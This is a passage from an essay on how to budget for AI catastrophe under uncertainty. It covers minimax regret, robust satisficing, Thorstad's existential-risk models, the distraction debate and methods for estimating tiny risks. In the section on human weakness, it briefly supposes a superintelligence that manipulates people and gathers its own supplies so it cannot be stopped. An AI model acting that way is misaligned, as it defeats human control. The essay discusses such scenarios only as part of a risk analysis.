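*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), a machine-learning paper, offers a more formal defence. It considers problems where success and failure are sharply divided and where at least one plan succeeds in every situation in which success is possible. Minimax regret always leads to such a plan, while expected value and the worst-case rule may not. Human survival clearly meets the first condition, but it may not meet the second, because a society with a limited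 budget may have no single plan that would let it survive in every future where survival is possible.

A robust plan can also be ambitious. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses expected value to handle uncertain numbers within each climate model, and minimax regret to handle the choice between models, where experts don't agree on the odds. The most robust policy cuts emissions faster. A similar combination might suit AI, where the evidence is better on some questions, such as how often a safeguard fails, than on others, but it would still require judgement. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), the worst-case rule is often too conservative in climate economics, and none of the available methods gives policymakers a single answer.

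### What goes on the list

Neither rule uses probabilities, so both are sensitive to which futures the analyst chooses to include. Suppose the analyst replaces the hopeless future with one in which a dangerous system escapes very suddenly and only strong defences help. In that future, the mitigation-heavy plan loses 40 units, the identification-heavy plan loses 100 and the mix loses 85. The mix now has a largest regret of 45 and a worst loss of 85, so the mitigation-heavy plan wins under both rules without the analyst having to argue that a sudden escape is likely.

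Adding hundreds more futures to the list may not help. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners are choosing a single quantity, such as the share of a budget that goes to mitigation, at most two of the listed futures are needed to determine the answer. They argue that planners who adopt these rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

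One remedy is to set rough limits on the odds. If everyone agrees that the sudden escape has at most a 10% chance, the mix's expected loss can't exceed 44.5 units, compared with 64 for the identification-heavy plan and 70 for the mitigation-heavy plan. The mix is then the most cautious choice again. Anderson and Zachary suggest a version of this in which planners agree only that an extreme scenario is less likely than a more ordinary one. Another remedy, used in Robust Decision Making, is for analysts to finish by searching for futures that would overturn their advice, but neither remedy helps with a danger that nobody has imagined.

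The choice under minimax regret also depends on which options are listed. Suppose a research gamble is added to the three plans, with the original three futures unchanged. The gamble loses 90 units if the danger comes soon or never becomes serious, but if the danger comes later, its discoveries leave society 15 units better off. The best result in the later-danger future is now a gain of 15 rather than a loss of 30. The largest regrets become 85 for the mitigation-heavy plan, 45 for the identification-heavy plan, 55 for the mix and 80 for the gamble. Minimax regret now favours the identification-heavy plan, although nobody wants the gamble and the three original plans work as before.

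This happens because regret compares each plan with the other available plans. As Anderson and Zachary note, this also lets people manipulate the decision. A laboratory that wanted more money for identification could propose the gamble knowing that the government would turn it down. Minimising the worst loss doesn't have this weakness, and the mix would still be the best plan under that rule.

Some theorists consider the reversal acceptable. The economist Jörg Stoye, whose work Anderson and Zachary describe, set out eight principles that together imply minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option should not change the choice among the old ones if, in every future, some existing option does at least as well. The gamble doesn't meet that condition, because it does better than every existing option when the danger comes later. On this view, people have more to regret in that future because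 the gamble would have let them achieve more. That may be a good reason to look for better research projects, but it is a weak reason to give up the mix when the one new project is too risky to choose.

### Settling for good enough

Lempert and others who use Robust Decision Making usually recommend a looser rule, which the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad call robust satisficing. Under this rule, planners choose the plan that gives acceptable results across the widest range of futures or probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is rational.

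The main argument for this view is that the best plan at someone's best-guess odds may be terrible at other odds that fit the evidence equally well. The mitigation-heavy plan is best at odds of 80/10/10, but at 10/80/10 its expected loss is 60.5 units, compared with 36.8 for the mix. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the possible sets of odds to the members of a committee. Maximising expected value at a best guess is like listening to only one member, planning for the worst is like listening only to the most pessimistic member, and robust satisficing is like taking a vote.

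If the society accepts an expected loss of up to 40 units, the mixed plan in the original table stays within that limit at every possible set of odds. The identification-heavy plan does so at about 73% of them and the mitigation-heavy plan at 60%.

These percentages give every set of odds equal weight, and averaging the sets that way gives each future a one-in-three chance. This is a problem because people who said they could not put a probability on the danger seem to have done so.

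Mogensen and Thorstad suggest, as a possible reply, that poor evidence may justify only a range of odds, with no single correct set within it. Measuring how much of the range favours a plan would then differ from estimating the probability that the plan is right. They are unsure whether this reply succeeds, partly because Lempert and his colleagues often call the odds "unknown", as if a correct answer existed. The reply is weaker still if planners count futures rather than sets of odds, because exactly one future will happen. None of this affects the mixed plan in the example, which passes at every set of odds, but it would matter if every plan failed at some odds.

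Settling for an acceptable plan might also let a society choose one that is worse than another in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating acceptability as a minimum requirement, so that people can still reject such a plan on other grounds.

It can be better to count the odds at which a plan is acceptable than the odds at which it is best. The mixed plan has the lowest expected loss at about 45% of all possible odds, the identification-heavy plan at 41% and the mitigation-heavy plan at 15%. Splitting the mixed plan into two almost identical versions would divide its 45% between them, as similar candidates split the vote in an election, and the identification-heavy plan would win. Counting the odds at which each plan is acceptable avoids this problem, because both versions can be acceptable at the same odds.

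This protection requires a fixed standard, such as a loss of 40 units. Users of Robust Decision Making more often ask for small regret, a standard that shifts whenever someone adds a better option. Lempert and two colleagues defended regret in 2003 by arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is better for catastrophes, because if humanity died out and nobody could have prevented it, there would be no regret in the technical sense, but it would still be a catastrophe. They leave open whether another voting method, with no pass mark, would be better still.

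### The case for avoiding the worst

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should guard against a serious harm even without proof that it will happen. Its strictest form is maximin, the rule of choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is appealing when the worst outcome is human extinction, because no later success could make up for it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the principle, but he takes this appeal seriously. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but he describes four conditions under which it is attractive. In one, the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating them anyway.

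The harder case is when nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues, against many economists, that such uncertainty is real and may apply to AI. He finds it tempting to eliminate the worst case but does not think the theory is settled. He ends the essay with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help.

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle, made in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is that there are risks on every side, so a rule against anything that might cause serious harm rules out every option, including doing nothing. Releasing a powerful AI system might cause a catastrophe, but Bostrom argues that delaying it could also lead to deaths. A precautionary rule therefore needs a way to decide which harms come first. Sunstein's attempt to rebuild the principle, in *Reconstructing the Precautionary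 Principle — and Managing Fear* (2012), starts with catastrophic risks. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, would instead keep cost-benefit analysis and change the US government's guidance so that agencies had to assess catastrophic risks properly.

Giving priority to preventing extinction does not settle how much to spend on it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1 million units and a programme would certainly prevent it. Under maximin, society should spend up to 1 million units on the programme, even if the chance of the catastrophe is one in a billion and the expected benefit is a thousandth of a unit.

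Minimax regret limits how much people should pay for a programme to prevent a catastrophe, but the limit is high. If the programme costs P, people who refuse it and then face the catastrophe have a regret of 1 million − P, while people who pay for it when there was no danger have a regret of P. They should therefore pay whenever P is less than 500,000, as they would if they thought the catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening.

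Defenders of caution can reply that no sensible planner would treat every imaginable danger this way. Planners can restrict the rule to plausible dangers, or look for cheap protection, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends. They can also cap the probability. If everyone agrees that the chance is at most 1%, the expected loss from refusing the programme is at most 10,000 units, so even a very cautious society should spend no more than that. With a cap of one in a million, it should spend no more than 1 unit.

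## The view that AI catastrophe should get a smaller share

Even a very cautious society has little reason to spend money on preventing a catastrophe that everyone agrees is extremely unlikely. Some sceptics make this argument about AI, and others say that nobody can estimate the odds well enough to guide policy. But some arguments for a smaller budget would hold even if the danger were high. A lot of funding depends on these arguments because, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, doubts about speculative future threats make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

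### How a high risk can make survival worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad assumes, as longtermists do, that future people count as much as anyone else, but he rejects their claim that preventing extinction matters far more than other good causes. He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. In it, every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r.

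Humanity survives this century with probability 1−r, the next one as well with probability (1−r)², and so on. The future is therefore worth

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth 4 centuries of human life. If r is 1%, it is worth 99.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1−r)/r for the rest, which comes to v/r. The gain is

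f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so a programme that cuts it by a tenth is worth the same whether r is high or low. If r is 20%, the programme raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. Surviving is worth 5 centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. If r is 1%, the chance rises only from 99% to 99.1%, but surviving is worth 100 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1 centuries. In the riskier world, the programme is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards.

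A pessimist does even worse if the programme lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Taking one point off a 20% risk gains 0.05 centuries, compared with one century for a 1% risk. Assuming that life keeps improving does not help much either. If the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as this one, the hundredth a hundred times, and so on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains only half a century.

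However, half a century of human life is still a great deal, and so is a tenth of a century. Ten billion people living for a century would live a trillion years in total, a tenth of which is 100 billion. Thorstad elsewhere uses $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best global health charities. At that price, 100 billion years of life would cost $10 trillion, far more than those charities could use. His model therefore undermines the claim that preventing extinction outweighs everything else, but it doesn't show that the right budget is small. He accepts that some measures may be cheap enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today. Jones defends such measures on that basis, as do Shulman and Thornley.

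### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk then drops to a permanent low level, q, the gain is

f·v·[1 − (1−r)^N] + f·r·(1−r)^(N−1) × v(1−q)/q

The first part is the value the programme adds during the dangerous period, which is never more than f × v. The second part is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of the safe period. The table shows the gain, in centuries of human life, from cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20%.

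| Risk per century once the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Humanity may become wiser, but he sees no detailed account of how that would make it thousands of times safer. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but he thinks the main dangers come from new technology, which will keep arriving. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis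 "probably false", but in the later version he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. If the danger lasted only one century, the formula would simplify to f × r × v/q, and a higher risk would make prevention more valuable. With a later risk of 0.1% per century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would gain 20 centuries, while cutting a 1% risk by a tenth would gain only one. Someone who sees AI as a single dangerous transition can therefore accept Thorstad's algebra and still want to spend more when the risk is higher.

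### Three corrections to published estimates

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates. Bostrom calculated that if Earth supported a billion people at a time for the next billion years, there would be 10 million billion future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them on average. Thorstad objects that this treats the risk over a billion years as a single event. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about 2 in a million per century. People today can affect the risk in their own century but have little control over it in the ten million centuries that follow.

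His second correction is to count the other dangers that remain. A 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. In the most favourable version, where the risk is 2% per century and 10 billion people live on Earth for a million years unless such a catastrophe ends humanity, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme also lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, above the $100 benchmark for health charities.

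The last correction is to population. Most demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then fall, but estimates of the future's value often assume that humanity will fill all the space available. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. In that case, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million people alive today and at most about 300 million future people. This benefit is still enormous, but people alive today account for at least a fifth of it, and a policy that raised the birth rate could matter as much as one that prevented extinction.

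In the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replied that Bostrom's argument requires only a small chance that the risk will eventually become very low, and that the programme does not have to cause this. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. A 1-in-400 chance that humanity will last as long adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan, which is more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

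The same point applies to the table above. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 160, or about 16 centuries, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Ord concedes that this might be a reason to distrust expected value, and that the benefits would fall from "overwhelming" to just "large" if the risk stayed high.

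*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* takes Ord's reply much further. It uses an estimate of 10^52 possible future people, so Thorstad's corrections could make prevention many thousands of times less valuable without changing the conclusion. But with numbers that large, a project with almost no chance of working would also beat every health charity, and evidence about how well it worked would make no practical difference. One reader added that the argument now depends on AI that can remove all other dangers, which will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible.

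Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* compares 20 combinations of assumptions about future risk and growth. A programme that removed a ten-thousandth of the risk for five years was about 100 million times more valuable under the best combination than under the worst. Adding a second dangerous period later on reduced the value by only about a fifth, so the case for reducing risk doesn't require a perfectly safe future after AI. But an estimate that varies so much with its assumptions can't set a budget, and the case for spending is more reliable when it is based on people alive today.

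### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

AI already harms people through biased decisions, fraud, fake images and loss of privacy. Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from these problems, and some think AI companies encourage such talk for that reason. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares these companies with the American cigarette makers who responded to evidence of harm in 1953 by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks.

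Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation.
- It helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
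- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that, if these effects occur, they distract from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down their industries' risks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Their evidence on politicians comes from a few cases, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published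 the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

The evidence on what ordinary people think is better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

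The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

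The participants read only five headlines, which is very different from following the news for years, and they had no money to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If a regulator has ten inspectors, for example, assigning some to biological weapons leaves fewer to check for bias. The distraction argument is therefore strongest when it is about particular budgets. Researchers could test it there by looking at what happened to other programmes when spending on catastrophic risk rose.

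Reducing some present harms also reduces existential risk if Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right that today's AI can already make an existential catastrophe more likely. People who want more spending on preventing catastrophe may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. According to CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on building public support for AI governance, warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, while concern rises when messages focus on closer harms such as lost jobs.

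### Human weakness as the source of danger

A different argument accepts that AI could be disastrous but puts the blame on people. Engineers give a system careless instructions, buyers believe the hype, officials fail to regulate and criminals misuse what they can get. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only where there is human weakness.
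2. Reducing the relevant weaknesses would therefore reduce the risk.
3. Society has good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

The third step is plausible, since better training and regulation would also prevent smaller accidents. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which weaknesses matter most. The first step is also vague. If every bad outcome counts as human weakness when traced back far enough, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't tell anyone what to fix. Some weaknesses may also be impossible to fix in time. Leading AI scientists disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong, which gives little reason to rely on human judgement.

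A related argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a computer that could destroy humanity is "don't build one". Others note that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues think people would have little chance of stopping a superintelligence once it was built, because it could earn money, manipulate people and find its own supplies. Earlier chances look better, but people can use them only if they recognise them, which is a reason to put resources into identifying risks.

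### How low the bar should be

Even a sceptic who is probably right may not be entitled to ignore the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely disregard it. Emergency rooms, for example, examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Price, a philosopher and former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday.

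Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died in the 1986 launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. He suggests that the acceptable risk for AI should be no higher than in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

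One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This is a fair answer to someone who trusts those estimates, but many sceptics don't accept them.

A low bar also gives very little guidance on how much to spend. A 1-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 34 expected American deaths, so at Jones's $10 million a life, removing it would be worth $340 million to the United States. Removing a 1% chance would be worth $34 trillion. Price's rule justifies attention to both risks, but the smaller might justify only enough spending to fund a research institute, while the larger might justify spending a large part of the economy.

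### What a false alarm costs

Price also mentions criminal courts, which demand strong evidence because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Measures against AI can also do harm if the danger turns out not to exist. Most of a budget as large as Jones's would then be wasted, and even a measure that costs the government almost nothing can be expensive if it delays useful technology. If advanced AI would add $2 trillion a year to the world economy, delaying it by a year would cost about $2 trillion.

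Defenders of precaution can answer that missing a real danger would be far worse. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, a tenth of Jones's figure, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. The year's delay would then be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 4,000. But nobody can check such a small reduction. A society that acted on similar claims about 100 dangers would lose $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, whether or not the claims were true. A low standard of evidence is therefore more appropriate for research, which wastes little if there is nothing to find, than for measures that delay a whole technology.

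People who doubt the danger often also doubt the benefits. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from superforecasters, who gave a 0.9% chance of extinction and a 2.75% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2100. The paper treats growth that fast as a sign of AI transforming the economy. Experts gave 5.1% and 25%, respectively. Someone who thinks AI will never be powerful enough to threaten humanity should usually expect to lose less by delaying it. A false alarm would do the most harm if AI turned out to be both very powerful and easy to control.

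Delaying AI also affects other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) therefore addresses which arrival date would minimise total existential risk, rather than the risk from AI alone. If AI would help prevent pandemics or wars, delaying it because of a false alarm would leave people exposed to them for longer.

Precautions can also concentrate power. Strict licensing might leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, and an authority strong enough to end the time of perils might be impossible to remove. A permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad's simpler example of protection that can backfire is asteroid deflection, since the same technology could push an asteroid towards Earth. These are good objections to some measures, but they don't apply to publishing test results or improving hospitals. Doing nothing may also concentrate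 power, if it lets the first company to build a very powerful system keep control of it.

### Paying for resilience instead

Sceptics who expect most alarms to be false can still support general resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock. Food stores, backup power and spare hospital beds would be useful in a war or a pandemic even if AI proved harmless. Thorstad's argument about population partly supports this approach. He cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people by as much as a tenth or a hundredth of the loss from extinction.

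Whether resilience is the better buy depends on how much of the total risk comes from AI. Suppose the same money could remove either 5% of the risk from AI or 1% of the risk from every danger, including AI. Resilience is better if

0.01 × (AI risk + other risks) > 0.05 × AI risk

which is true when the other risks add up to more than four times the AI risk. If they come to 4%, the two options are equally good when the AI risk is 1%. A sceptic who puts the AI risk at 0.1% would choose resilience, which lowers the total by 0.041 percentage points instead of 0.005. Someone who puts it at 10% would choose the AI programme, which lowers the total by 0.5 points instead of 0.14.

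The example favours resilience because it assumes equal protection against every danger. Stored food helps only if some people survive, and it wouldn't stop people from gradually losing influence to machines. If resilience had no effect on the AI risk, the balance point would fall from 1% to 0.8%. The sceptic would still choose resilience, but it couldn't replace work on AI for anyone who thought AI was the main threat.

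Resilience works best against misuse. Vaccines and systems that detect new germs protect people whether or not AI helped design the germ, so sceptics and worried experts can agree to pay for them. Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package would go to defences of this kind.

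## How far small probabilities of catastrophe can be estimated

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% should choose different protection from someone who puts it at 10%. Informed people hold both views, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. Estimates of very small risks have been wrong even in physics, where the theory is much better.

### What a quiet record shows

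A long run without disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk is p each year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p that would have made the actual record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives, when n is large,

highest plausible yearly risk ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred quiet years therefore rule out only risks above about 3% a year. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 quiet years.

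ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By the exact formula, four years without an AI catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 53%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was ever that high, so people must base their lower estimates on something other than this record. AI has also changed so much since 2022 that the four years are not repeated trials of the same thing.

People can only look back on a past they survived, so they would find no human extinction in it however dangerous it had been. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) describe this problem in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* and credit Gordon Woo with a partial remedy, which is to count near misses. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year, a century of records will probably contain no impacts, but it may contain several close passes.

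Small events can also help estimate the probability of large ones when the same process produces both. Astronomers have seen thousands of minor asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the rare, huge ones. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept this method for asteroids because they are a purely physical system, but they see no comparable method for AI.

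Small probabilities can be estimated for some narrower questions about AI. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict how often queries will make a model likely to give a particular output once many people use it. Researchers try a few hundred queries, measure how likely each is to produce the output, and use the pattern among the highest values to estimate how common queries with even higher values are. In one set of tests, with samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method's average error on a logarithmic scale was between a fifth and a quarter of a rival method's. It worked even when no query in the sample was as likely to produce the output as those it was predicting.

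A company could use this to forecast how often a safeguard will fail, if its customers make the same kinds of requests as its testers. To estimate the chance of human extinction, it would also need a theory of what happens after the safeguard fails.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Where a theory exists, it can produce extremely small numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, warn that such a number is the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

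P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds it solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the reader's estimate, while the possibility that the report is sound contributes about one in a billion. The reader should therefore put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

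A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
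- The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A flaw in the argument for a moderate risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it, so a flaw could raise it far more than lower it. The formula therefore has little effect on someone who puts the AI risk at 10%, and may even lower the figure. It matters much more to someone who puts the risk at one in a million. If that person's argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is about 0.1%.

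The remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the extra risk from flawed arguments falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

### The collider safety reports

Particle physicists had to make such arguments in public. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened on Long Island in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Two teams replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

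The teams used this to calculate upper limits on the risk. One team's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, while the other's ranged up to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths for the first and up to 60,000 for the second. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. According to *New Scientist*, the leader of one of the teams called the multiplication "absurd".

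Kent noted that these were upper limits, not estimates. The true risk could be zero, and the physicists had good theoretical reasons to think it was. But anyone who relies on the limit alone has to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were that high. British rules on nuclear waste allowed no more than about a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 1 in 10^15 a year, far below any upper limit the teams had established.

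The second team initially said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, but by then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the collider based partly on the original paper.

The original argument also treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is poor evidence, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion a year. The mistake turned out to be harmless, but the experts who checked the original argument had missed it. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in one of the safety papers. If each step has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%.

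CERN's physicists did better with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, that black holes which didn't evaporate would keep an electric charge and so be detectable elsewhere in nature, and that if both claims were wrong, black holes would already have consumed dense stars from within. Each argument still applies if the ones before it fail. *Probing the Improbable* sets a stricter standard. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole case has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%, which nobody had shown.

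Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists, cited probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is vastly greater than the estimate itself. Opponents sued to stop the machine, but no court judged the science, as Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case*. A court that tried would have struggled to find a neutral expert, since physicists had careers at stake and everyone else stood to lose their lives if the machine proved dangerous.

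People estimating the risk from AI rely mostly on one another's judgment, because they don't have a tested theory or a natural experiment billions of years long, both of which the physicists had.

### Surveys of researchers

In a 2020 review, Beard and colleagues found that every source that put a number on the risk from AI relied at least partly on someone's opinion. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey since then, with responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording, and these are the figures Jones cites.

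About 15% of the people invited to take the survey responded. Researchers who worry about catastrophe may have been more likely to reply, though the survey covered many other questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a deeper bias, since people often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and such people can easily believe it will end the world. Expertise in building AI also isn't expertise in how societies collapse or recover.

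Survey estimates of AI risk depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70% afterwards. These people had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for worry, so their answers are very weak evidence of the actual risk.

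Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates. When researchers asked members of the public for odds of "1 in n", alongside examples such as an asteroid strike, the answers were roughly a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. Most people seem to treat 1% as the lowest available answer. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute staff member said the size of this effect was surprising. Few people have studied how to forecast very low probabilities.

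### Tournaments and panels

The institute's own approach is to have people debate before they give their final estimates. In its 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but hardly any changed their minds. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

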